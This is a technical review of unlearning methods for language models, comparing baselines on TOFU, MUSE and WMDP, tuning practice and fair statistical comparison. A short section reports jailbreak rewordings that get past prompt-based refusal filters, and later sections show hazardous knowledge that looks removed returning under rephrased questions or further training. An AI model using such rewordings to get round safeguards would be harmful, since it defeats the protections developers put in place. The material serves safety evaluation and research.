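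*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that the direction stays fixed while c determines the size of the shift. The right c depends on the layer because activation lengths differ between layers. With c set to 10, training pushes the model to shrink activations with a typical length of 50 to a fifth of their length, but to stretch those with a typical length of 2 fivefold. Adaptive RMU, a variant, instead sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. For ordinary RMU, Dorna and colleagues tried c values of 1, 10 and 100 and tried applying the loss at layer 6, 11 or 16 of a 16-layer model. They updated only the chosen layer and the two before it.

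RMU can use plain documents as its forget set, because its loss doesn't depend on a correct answer. This makes it practical for hazardous knowledge, where a developer may have many papers on a subject but no list of questions. It is less suited to matching a retrained model, because it pushes activations on the forget set toward one random point, while a model that had never seen those texts would still process them as ordinary language.

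### The 2024 comparison on WMDP

Researchers usually cite *The WMDP Benchmark* as the source of RMU, but its March 2024 version tested a related method called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). Like RMU, CUT changes activations on the forget set and preserves them on the retain set, but it uses a direction that represents ignorance of the subject instead of a random vector. This direction is the model's activation for a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" minus its activation for the same prompt with "an expert". The results below are for CUT, and RMU's may differ.

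"The WMDP Benchmark" compared CUT with LLMU, SCRUB and SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important to the forget set. All the methods were applied to Zephyr-7B. Random guessing would score 25% on each multiple-choice test.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber-security (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
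| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |

LLMU lost twice as many points on MMLU as on the hazardous biology questions, and its MT-Bench score was the lowest possible. CUT brought accuracy on both hazardous subjects close to guessing and lost only 1.5 points on MMLU. On the larger Yi-34B, it lowered biology accuracy from 76.3% to 30.9% and lost 3.9 points on MMLU.

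This was good evidence in 2024 that changing activations could remove hazardous knowledge with less damage. It is weaker evidence that CUT beat the best simple alternative, because the comparison left out GradDiff. The researchers had collected harmless texts on biology and computing as retain data, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia articles, which were less likely to reteach the forgotten material. Yao and co-authors, by contrast, found that gradient ascent was more stable when the retained text came from the same domain as the forget set. Each baseline may therefore need its own retain data.

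### OpenUnlearning's ranking

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% split of *TOFU* with Llama-3.2-1B. Besides GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, they included:

- IdkNLL, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.
- IdkDPO, which uses DPO to make that reply more likely than the true answer.
- AltPO, which does the same with plausible false answers that the model itself wrote.
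- UNDIAL, which lowers the true token's logit by a set amount and trains the model to match the adjusted outputs.

They combined ten measurements into three scores. The forgetting score uses four measures of remaining knowledge, including extraction strength, which reflects how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches the retrained model on four membership-inference tests. The utility score combines *TOFU*'s model utility with a test for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors.

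The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. An appendix also ranks the methods without the privacy score.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
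| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The appendix repeats 0.58 as the retrained model's score without privacy, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47, the value in the table above.

SimNPO ranks first when the privacy score is included and sixth when it is left out, while GradDiff moves from last to first. GradDiff removes far more than retraining would. This raises its forgetting score but lowers its score on the membership tests, because the model's losses on the forget set become abnormally high. Without the privacy score, six of the eight methods beat the retrained model, so that ranking is unsuitable for data removal. It is more suitable for removing a hazardous subject, where more forgetting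 is usually better.

Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different orders, and that the rule for choosing each method's settings matters too. They chose settings based only on forgetting and utility, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model. This rule favours settings that forget too much, which may explain much of NPO's privacy score of 0.06. SimNPO forgot almost exactly as much as retraining, although its settings weren't chosen for that. It may have ranked first partly because none of its tested settings forgot more without losing utility.

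SimNPO's lead of 0.01 over RMU is also too small to mean much when it comes from one model and one forget set. The result supports including both as baselines but does not establish that SimNPO is the best method.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Two later studies each used GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU as baselines for a new method. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested them on *TOFU* with two Llama 3 models and on both parts of *MUSE* with Llama-2-7B. Their unlearning score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. Forgetting is the fraction of the distance from the original model to the retrained model that the method covers. It is capped at 1, so overshooting the retrained model does not reduce it.

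| Method | *TOFU*, 8B model | *TOFU*, 3B model | *MUSE*, books | *MUSE*, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.411 | 0.476 |
| NPO | 0.742 | 0.686 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| SimNPO | 0.774 | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.689 | 0.506 |

SimNPO scored highest on three tasks and lowest on the news articles, where NPO did best. A study of memorised text that includes only one of the two may therefore use the weaker baseline for its data.

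None of the four methods came close to the retrained model on *TOFU*'s own test. With the 8B model, SimNPO had the best forget quality, at about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and RMU had the worst, at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. RMU's very low value is consistent with its mechanism, which isn't designed to imitate a model that never saw the data. NPO scored about 10⁻⁷ here but exceeded 0.05 in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who used a different model and reported each method at its peak.

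The second study, *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used the 10% split of *TOFU* with six Llama and Qwen models, as well as *MUSE* and WMDP. For *TOFU*, it scored erasure of the forget set, performance on retained material, and the language quality of answers to forgotten questions, as judged by another language model. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on *TOFU* and Zephyr-7B on WMDP. Higher *TOFU* scores are better.

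| Model | *TOFU* erasure | *TOFU* retention | *TOFU* language | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber-security (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| GradDiff | 6.99 | 5.36 | 0.39 | 27.4 | 26.6 | 44.4 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 7.23 | 7.00 | 3.51 | 26.2 | 31.6 | 50.5 |
| RMU | 6.95 | 6.71 | 0.26 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 49.4 |

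Yang and colleagues combine the three *TOFU* scores into a root mean square. This measure ranks the methods in the same order for all six models: SimNPO, RMU, NPO, GradDiff. That is unusually consistent, but it depends on the formula. A root mean square can be high even when one of the three scores is nearly zero. The original Llama-3.1-8B, with no unlearning, scored 5.58, level with RMU and ahead of NPO at 5.44. The harmonic mean of the same three scores is 5.3 for SimNPO, 2.3 for NPO, 1.0 for GradDiff and 0.7 for RMU. SimNPO stays first, but RMU falls from second to last because its answers to forgotten questions are almost unreadable.

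On WMDP, all four methods brought biology accuracy close to chance, so they differ mainly in how much they lowered MMLU accuracy. GradDiff lost 14 points and the other three lost between 8 and 9. Even GradDiff was far more effective than LLMU had been in 2024, when LLMU left biology accuracy at 59.5% after a similar loss on MMLU. CUT's large lead in that 2024 comparison was therefore partly due to weak baselines, although none of these four methods kept MMLU accuracy as high as CUT did.

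The two 2026 studies also report different results for GradDiff on the same benchmark. On the *MUSE* books, Tang and Khanna's GradDiff model still had a verbatim overlap of 36% with the text it was meant to forget and scored 60% on retained knowledge. Yang and colleagues' model had an overlap of zero and scored 29%. The first run removed too little, and the second badly damaged the model. Yang and colleagues list ICLM-7B as well as Llama-2-7B-chat for *MUSE*, so part of the gap may come from the starting models. Whatever the cause, a researcher must rerun a baseline rather than copy its published score into a new table.

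### Prompting and filtering

A developer can also stop unwanted answers without changing the model's weights. One way is to add an instruction or examples to the prompt. Another is to check each question with a detector and replace or refuse the questions it flags.

Yang and colleagues tested four such methods with Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% split of *TOFU*. The jailbreak test rewords the prompt to get around the restriction.

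| Method | Forget questions detected (%) | Detected after a jailbreak (%) | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.0 | 49.0 | 7.17 |
| In-context unlearning | 77.8 | 31.4 | 6.84 |
| Filter-prompting | 94.3 | 94.3 | 7.06 |
| Guardrail | 96.8 | 95.6 | 7.65 |

All four scored much higher than SimNPO for language quality on forget questions, where SimNPO scored 3.51. The two filters also caught almost as many questions after the jailbreak as before. Every method had exactly the original model's retention score of 7.456, so either the methods never blocked a retained question or the researchers computed that score without them. A fair test would measure how often a filter refuses harmless questions about similar subjects.

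However, the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Even with the filter on, a few per cent of forget questions get through. Dorna and colleagues leave these methods out of their comparison, partly because they consider them impractical once many deletion requests accumulate.

Whether a filter belongs among the baselines depends on the claim made for the new method. If the claim is that a hosted chatbot no longer answers certain questions, a filter is a necessary baseline, because it may achieve this with less computation and less damage. The new method then needs some further advantage, such as working when an attacker has the weights. If the claim is data removal, a filter can't meet the goal, because it leaves the model unchanged. It can still help researchers check their measurements. If the filtered model passes a test of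 forgetting, the test is measuring only the output.

### A set for each goal

Retain-set fine-tuning, light gradient ascent and GradDiff are cheap enough to run in every study. The published methods to add depend on the goal.

| Goal | Published methods to add | Main reference |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fine-tuned facts | NPO and SimNPO, both with a retain loss | Retrained model |
| Removing memorised text | NPO, SimNPO and RMU | Retrained model, or an estimate from unseen text |
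| Removing hazardous knowledge | RMU, SimNPO and a filter | Original model and the score from guessing |

For fine-tuned facts, retraining a model for comparison is feasible, and SimNPO has the best record against the other three methods. NPO is worth including because it differs from SimNPO only in its forget term, so comparing the two shows whether removing the original model from the loss helps on that data. RMU is a lower priority because it pushes activations toward a random target and matches the retrained model poorly.

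For memorised text, the results on books and news articles favour different methods, so a study needs both NPO and SimNPO. RMU came second on both books and news in Tang and Khanna's comparison, and it can train on the passages alone, without any questions. Researchers who use RMU should also check that the unlearned model's output is still readable.

For hazardous knowledge, RMU is the most relevant published method because the paper that introduced it addressed this problem. RMU works on activations, while SimNPO works on output probabilities. If the budget allows only one of them, the better choice is the one less like the new method, since GradDiff already covers simple changes to the loss.

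The fixed-refusal version of LLMU is worth adding to any of these baseline sets when the forget set consists of unwanted answers and the developer has no good answers to replace them.

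## Tuning every baseline equally and comparing like with like

Baselines need tuning too, because a good method can look weak with bad settings. Researchers usually try many settings while developing their own method, then run each baseline a few times with the settings from its original paper. Those settings suited a different model and dataset, so part of the new method's lead may come from the extra tuning.

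For example, suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores across settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 50 trials should score about 9 points above the average, and the best of five about 4.7. A researcher who runs 50 trials of one method and five of the other should therefore expect the first to lead by about 4 points solely because it had more trials.

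### How settings change a ranking

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, RMU beat KL Min on LLaVA-1.5-7B at a shared learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but lost to it at 5 × 10⁻⁵. After a separate search for each method, KL Min ranked third of nine and RMU fifth.

On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, KL Min ranked only seventh. After unlearning, the model still answered 88.81% of multiple-choice image questions about the forgotten concepts correctly, compared with 88.82% before. But the learning-rate search stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵ on this model, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA. KL Min did best at the highest rate tried on both models, so its failure on Qwen may only mean that the range was too low. On each model, six of the eight methods that have a learning rate did best at one end of their range, so even these tuned results may understate what some methods can do.

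The same study tried four learning rates for IDK, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know. On questions about types of fruit, the three lower rates left Qwen's accuracy essentially unchanged after eight passes through the data, and only the highest, 2 × 10⁻⁴, produced forgetting. A researcher who ran IDK only at 10⁻⁴ would have concluded that it doesn't work.

Text-only models give a similar result for RMU. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tested ATWU, a method that learns which words of a forget example carry the unwanted information and concentrates the forget loss on them. They tuned ATWU and its rivals with one two-stage search on the 10% split of *TOFU*:

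1. They ran 50 trials of each method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, starting from the settings its original paper recommends. An optimiser used the results so far to choose each new trial.
2. They moved the best settings to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran five more trials that varied only the learning rate.

For the final scores, a language model judged the answers to reworded questions. Unlearning quality is the percentage fall in the score on the forget set minus the percentage fall on the retain set. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general instructions with the original model's, so 50 means equal quality. The researchers chose settings using the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets, shown in the last column.

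| Method | Fall in forget score (%) | Fall in retain score (%) | Unlearning quality | Win rate | Extraction-strength gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 48.0 | 0.742 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 0.798 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 50.5 | 0.828 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 50.5 | 0.956 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 11.0 | 0.910 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 58.0 | 0.940 |

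Excluding JensUn, ATWU scored highest and RMU came second. JensUn, which uses a bounded measure of the difference between output distributions for both losses, scored slightly higher than RMU but badly damaged the model's general answers.

Earlier work ranked RMU below several preference-based methods on *TOFU*. Yüce and colleagues explain that those studies tuned the weights of the two losses within narrow ranges, but not the learning rate, the layer at which RMU acts or the size of its target vector. Choosing the wrong layer can by itself change RMU's score greatly. In their own search, they selected layer 4, far from the usual settings for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

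RMU may still have room to improve, because its best learning rate was near the top of the search range in both stages (4.88 × 10⁻⁵ in the first, where the limit was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 2.21 × 10⁻⁴ in the second). RMU also beat ATWU on the measure that guided the search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RMU is a strong baseline on this task, but weaker evidence that ATWU is better. GradDiff stayed far behind with the same number of trials, so equal tuning does not make every baseline competitive.

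### A tuning procedure

A fair search treats retain-set fine-tuning, GradDiff and the published baselines in the same way as the new method:

1. Give every method the same number of trials, and count the trials run while developing the new method.
2. Search comparable ranges, such as a factor of ten either side of each method's recommended learning rate. If the best value is at the end of a range, extend the range.
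3. Choose settings on one set of data and measure the final scores on another.
4. Fix the selection rule before the search starts, including how it chooses between saved versions of a model.
5. Report the number of trials, the ranges, the chosen values and the total computing time, including evaluation.

Equal trial counts can favour simple methods, because 50 trials cover GradDiff's few settings more thoroughly than RMU's many interacting settings. If a plot of a method's best score so far against the number of trials is still rising when the search ends, that method needed more trials.

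The separation in step 3 applies to both the forget set and the retain set. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* uses five images of each concept for unlearning and for choosing settings, then tests on ten other images with reworded questions. With so few training images, the researchers did not set any aside for selection alone, but they recommend a separate selection set when more images are available.

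On *TOFU*, a researcher could tune a method's settings by removing one group of authors, then use the same settings to remove a different group. This tests whether the method works on a new deletion request without retuning.

Fully evaluating every trial may cost too much. Yüce and colleagues spent about $180 on judging-model fees for one final evaluation, so they used extraction strength during the search. Such a substitute can be misleading. With the 1B model, ATWU and the rival method FUNDIAL had almost equal extraction-strength gaps (0.717 and 0.712) but very different unlearning qualities (78.1 and 35.4). A sensible compromise is to search with the cheaper measure, then run the full evaluation on each method's best few settings, using data kept separate from the final test.

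### Selection rules that use the retrained model

Some papers, such as *Deep Unlearn*, choose hyperparameters partly by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model, which a practitioner would not have. Their results show how well each method performs when its best settings can be identified, which favours unstable methods such as gradient ascent.

Rules that don't use the retrained model have a different weakness. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* selects the settings that maximize the retain score minus the forget score on the training examples. When the goal is data removal, this may push the forget score far past the target.

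A researcher can tune methods without the real retrained model by using a practice deletion. The researcher picks a different forget set of the same kind, trains one model without it, and tunes every method to match that model. The same settings are then used on the real forget set. On *TOFU*, training the practice model takes only one extra fine-tuning run. For a large pretrained model, even one retraining may take too much compute, and the researcher would have to estimate the target from unseen text. Reporting results both with and without access to the real retrained model would show how much each method depends on an ideal choice of settings.

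### Three fair comparisons

Even well-tuned methods usually balance forgetting and utility differently. If one forgets more and another preserves more utility, a single pair of scores can't show which is better.

The most complete comparison plots forgetting against utility for every setting and saved model. A point can be ignored if another point from the same method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining points form a curve of that method's best trade-offs. A method is better overall if its curve is better everywhere, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much utility the user will give up.

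A comparison at equal utility fixes how much performance the model must keep and shows which method forgets more. This suits a developer who can't release a model that has lost more than, say, two points on a general test. A comparison at equal forgetting suits a regulator or customer who specifies what the model must no longer do, because it fixes the required forget score and shows which method preserves more utility.

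The numbers in this example are invented. A research group wants to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. Lower accuracy on the hazardous questions is better, and guessing scores 25%. The group measures utility with MMLU.

| Invented run | Hazardous questions correct (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 | 58 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 62 | 58 |
| New method, published setting | 30 | 54 |
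| GradDiff, published setting | 36 | 50 |
| GradDiff, tuned with a larger retain weight | 32 | 55 |
| GradDiff, tuned with a smaller retain weight | 28 | 53 |

At the published settings, the new method beats GradDiff on both measures. The two tuned GradDiff runs have MMLU scores just above and just below the new method's 54%. Linear interpolation between these runs gives GradDiff 30% on the hazardous questions at 54% on MMLU, the same as the new method. The two methods therefore tie whether they are compared at equal MMLU or at equal forgetting. The group should confirm this by running GradDiff at a setting between the two, since the true curve may not be straight.

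### Equal utility by mixing weights

Finding a setting that gives exactly the required utility can take many runs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a calibration that adjusts a model after unlearning instead. If w₀ stands for the original model's weights and w_u for the unlearned model's, they build a mixed model with weights

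(1 − m) · w₀ + m · w_u,

where m is between 0 and 1. At m = 0 this is the original model, and at m = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. They choose the largest m for which the mixed model still keeps a share τ of the original model's score on the retain set, with τ close to 1. They then compare the methods only on the forget set.

They score both sets by extraction strength. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first five before it can complete the rest exactly, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on the retain set and τ is 0.95, so the mixed model must score above 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. An aggressive run might score only 0.40 at m = 1 but pass 0.76 at m = 0.3, so the comparison uses its forget score at m = 0.3.

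Wang and colleagues found that both scores change fairly smoothly with m, whereas small changes in a method's settings can have large and unpredictable effects. Mixing also needs no further training. The table gives extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B on *TOFU* after calibration, with each method's settings tuned beforehand. Lower values mean less of the text can be extracted.

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
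|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| GradDiff | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| Ascent with a KL term | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

On every split, the best method was either GradDiff or ascent with a KL term. Wang and colleagues conclude that these older methods are still competitive when the weight of the retain term suits the task. The result does not hold for Phi-1.5, where NPO had the lowest forget score on the 1% split and plain gradient ascent had the lowest on the other two. But gradient ascent barely changed the score for paraphrased answers on the 5% split, so its apparent lead there may come from the model losing one exact wording.

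RMU's poor result conflicts with the later one from Yüce and colleagues. The earlier study applied RMU to layer 21, whereas their search on a newer Llama model chose layer 4, so the choice of layer may explain much of the difference. The two studies also disagree about GradDiff, but the disagreement depends on the measure. On the 10% split, GradDiff's extraction strength on the forget set was about 0.10 in both studies. Yet in the later study the judge's forget score fell by only 40%, because the model often still answered reworded questions correctly.

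The calibration did not make retention quite equal. On the 10% split, gradient ascent kept about 85% of the original model's retain score after mixing and RMU kept about 95%, so gradient ascent had an easier condition to meet. Mixing can also only weaken unlearning, so if a run forgot too little, no value of m up to 1 will correct it. The calibrated model is a blend that the method itself did not produce, so papers should report the unmixed scores as well. For data removal, the calibrated comparison should use the distance from the retrained model's score.

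### Equal forgetting in SAUL

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, take the opposite approach and fix the amount of forgetting. Their method requires the forget loss L_F to reach a threshold t, and lowers the retain loss as far as it can under that condition. A number λ sets the strength of the forget term. During training it changes to

max(0, λ + μ · (t − L_F)),

where μ is a positive setting. For example, suppose λ is 1, μ is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. A forget loss of 2 raises λ to 2, which strengthens the forgetting. A forget loss of 6 lowers it to 0, and the method then trains only on the retain set until the forget loss falls too far.

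On *TOFU*'s 1% split, Choi and colleagues tuned the methods to reach a ROUGE score of about 0.03 or less on the forget set where possible, then compared their utility. Utility is the harmonic mean of a language model's judgements of answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. Single AdamW uses one optimiser for both losses, while Dual AdamW keeps separate optimiser statistics for each. Sharp Min–Max accounts for how each loss responds to small changes in the weights, and appears here with SAUL's rule for adjusting λ added.

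| Method | ROUGE on the forget set | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Single AdamW | 0.02 | 48.01 ± 1.50 |
| Dual AdamW | 0.02 | 61.87 ± 0.87 |
| Sharp Min–Max with the λ rule | 0.01 | 67.11 ± 0.25 |
| SAUL | 0.02 | 72.79 ± 0.54 |
| BLUR | 0.28 | 71.40 ± 2.50 |

SAUL's utility was at least 5.7 points higher than that of the other methods that met the forgetting condition. BLUR, which treats forgetting and retention as two nested problems, had almost the same utility as SAUL, and a reader comparing only utility might have called the two equal. Choi and colleagues excluded BLUR because it still revealed too much of the forget set.

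The choice of level affects which methods count as having forgotten enough. In other studies of *TOFU*, retrained models had ROUGE scores of about 0.4, because any model that has learned the style of the answers shares some words with them. If the goal is data removal, a score of 0.02 is therefore probably far past the target, and BLUR's 0.28 may be closer to it. Comparing methods near the retrained model's score could rank them differently.

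The researchers matched the methods less completely on the other benchmarks. On WMDP, all the methods brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to guessing, and SAUL scored 0.542 on MMLU against 0.540 for BLUR. On the *MUSE* books, they tuned only SAUL and BLUR towards the same forget score and ran the others at their default settings, so those results don't compare all the methods at equal forgetting.

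### Seeds, paired differences and intervals

Two runs with the same settings can give different results if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines things like the order of the training examples. The best run in the search may have scored highest partly by luck, so the researcher should repeat each method's chosen setting with several new seeds.

The best design pairs the runs, so that for each seed the new method and the control start from the same original model and use the same forget and retain sets. An unusually hard forget set then affects both methods, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect.

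Continuing the invented example, suppose the research group holds MMLU at 54% and repeats both methods with five seeds. These are the percentages of hazardous questions answered correctly:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 29 | 33 | 27 | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| GradDiff | 30 | 34 | 27 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

If the group ignores the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4.6 to 2.6 points, which is consistent with an advantage for either method. The paired differences vary much less, and their interval runs from about −1.9 to −0.1. The new method probably forgets slightly more, but a one-point advantage may not justify a more complicated method.

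The test questions are another source of uncertainty. *TOFU*'s 1% split has 40 forget questions about only two authors, and a method's results on questions about the same author are likely to be correlated. Researchers need several different forget sets to learn how a method would do on other authors, because running more seeds on the same set will not show this.

Many published comparisons don't report how much results vary between runs. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* uses a single seed, and Yüce and colleagues ran each final model once, so neither can show how much its rankings would change in a repeat. *SAUL* does report spreads. On *TOFU*, its lead over the next method that met the forgetting condition is many times larger than the spreads. On WMDP, its difference of 0.002 from BLUR is smaller than either method's spread (0.003 and 0.004), so the two are effectively tied.

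Stability on one test does not guarantee stability on another. When Choi and colleagues removed the λ rule from SAUL, with settings chosen on the original questions, utility was 57.32 ± 0.48 on those questions but 51.44 ± 15.83 on paraphrased ones. Models that scored nearly the same on the original questions differed greatly when the wording changed.

### Stating the added value

A new method's results should include its advantage over both retain-set fine-tuning and the combined control. For knowledge removal, let S be the forget score of each tuned method among runs that keep the required utility, with lower scores better. The two advantages are

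S(fine-tuning) − S(new method) and S(combined control) − S(new method).

For data removal, S should again be the distance from the retrained model's score.

In the invented example, the new method is 32 points better than fine-tuning but only one point better than GradDiff. A paper that reported only the advantage over fine-tuning would be accurate but misleading, because GradDiff already achieves 31 of those 32 points. A clearer statement would be: "With MMLU accuracy of at least 54% and 50 trials per method, our method lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by one point more than GradDiff (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9, five seeds)." The paper could then give the advantage over fine-tuning with its own interval.

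### The cost of large searches

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether each baseline needs a long search. In *UnlearningSoup*, they argue that repeated tuning takes a lot of compute and that the best settings often fail on another model or dataset. They tuned seven methods on *TOFU*'s 10% split, with seven runs for each method. With Llama-3.1-8B, this took 4.8 GPU-hours for GradDiff, 8.4 for NPO and about 40 for all seven methods combined.

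Results from Yüce and colleagues support the point about transfer. They searched for settings on the 10% split and reused them on the smaller ones. With the 8B model, JensUn's unlearning quality was 88.3 on the 10% split and zero on the 1% split. The number of passes was the same, so the model received only about a tenth as many updates on the 1% split.

Yang and colleagues propose replacing most of the search with mixing. They train two models that differ only in their random seed and test mixtures of the original model with the better of the two, narrowing down the best proportion as in a binary search. They then mix the result with the other model in the same way. Testing a mixture is much faster than training a model. For GradDiff on the 1B model, one training run took 10.45 minutes, while measuring extraction strength took 0.05 minutes. Across the benchmarks, this method found a good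 model 2.4 to 3.3 times faster than repeated tuning.

Mixing also changed the ranking of the baselines. On Llama-3.1-8B, GradDiff's combined score for erasure and retention rose from 6.23 to 7.19, above tuned SimNPO's 7.12. Its answers to questions about the forgotten material were still poor, with a language score of 2.1 against 6.1 for the original model. The combined score includes extraction strength, the measure used to guide the tuning and the mixing, so it is not a fully independent test.

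This is a good argument against very large searches, but not against equal ones. If a new method uses mixing to find a better model, its baselines should be allowed to use it too. Old settings can also save some work, even when they need adjusting. Yang and colleagues found that searches on WMDP and *MUSE* were generally faster when they started from their *TOFU* settings than from scratch. A group with little computing power could therefore give every method seven runs, starting from settings that worked elsewhere, and present the scores as what each method achieves in seven runs.

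## Repeating the comparison under stronger tests

Even a well-tuned comparison at equal utility usually relies on one kind of forget score, such as accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Different changes to a model can produce the same score. The model may have lost the facts, stopped answering questions in one format, or kept the facts in its inner layers while its last layer stopped using them. A different test can distinguish these cases, so two methods that tied on the standard test may score very differently on another.

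The controls also have to be evaluated on the stronger test, because the new method's scores alone don't show whether it keeps its advantage. Suppose rewording the questions raises a new method's accuracy on hazardous questions from 30% to 45%. Its advantage over GradDiff has grown if GradDiff rises from 31% to 60%, but has reversed if GradDiff rises only to 35%.

### Rephrased questions

Doshi and Stickland tested models unlearned with LLMU (without its loss on unrelated answers) and with RMU by asking the same multiple-choice questions in other ways. They replaced technical terms with common words, rewrote the questions as poems, translated them, or put five answered questions on another subject before them. The table gives the highest accuracy from any of these changes. The last column, discussed below, gives accuracy on the standard questions after further training on ordinary web text.

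| Model and WMDP subject | Method | Standard questions (%) | Best rewording (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology (originally 66.3%) | LLMU | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| | RMU | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr, cyber-security (originally 42.0%) | LLMU | 14.3 | 14.3 | 41.8 |
| | RMU | 10.6 | 24.1 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3, biology (originally 71.0%) | LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
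| | RMU | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3, cyber-security (originally 46.6%) | LLMU | 1.0 | 17.8 | 47.1 |
| | RMU | 6.0 | 16.4 | 46.8 |

In all four cases, the method that seemed to forget more on the standard questions forgot less when the questions were reworded. Guessing would score 25%, so the very low standard scores mostly reflect unanswered questions. With Llama on biology, LLMU was right on 59.4% of the questions it answered, which implies that it answered only about 5% of them. RMU answered about 36% and was right on 29.6% of those, close to guessing. LLMU's lower score therefore came from answering less often. Translating the questions into Hindi brought back many correct answers.

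The highest of many scores is partly luck, so a maximum slightly above 25% is weak evidence of remaining knowledge. Doshi and Stickland don't report the original models' accuracy on the reworded questions, which may be harder for any model. They also ran neither retain-set fine-tuning nor plain gradient ascent, so their results show that the ranking of two published methods can reverse, but not whether either method beats these simple baselines.

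*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does include GradDiff. For each topic to be forgotten, such as the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, its benchmark, SUITE, lists 25 facts. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, for example how many seconds into the flight Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question leaves out the topic's name, for example by referring to the disaster of January 1986. Each question has 15 further wordings, and a fact counts as known if any wording of any question reveals it.

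In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger facts using only direct questions. JensUn++, their own extension of JensUn, trains the model to refuse with a fixed sentence, even when its response already begins with the first words of the true answer.

| Method | Facts known, direct questions (%) | Facts known, all questions (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
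| Original model | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 23.8 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 40.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 45.7 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 |

On direct questions, RMU forgot only one fact fewer than GradDiff and had about twice its retain accuracy, so it looked much better overall. When all the questions were used, the RMU model produced every fact in some form. Most of GradDiff's forgetting persisted, but GradDiff had also badly damaged the model.

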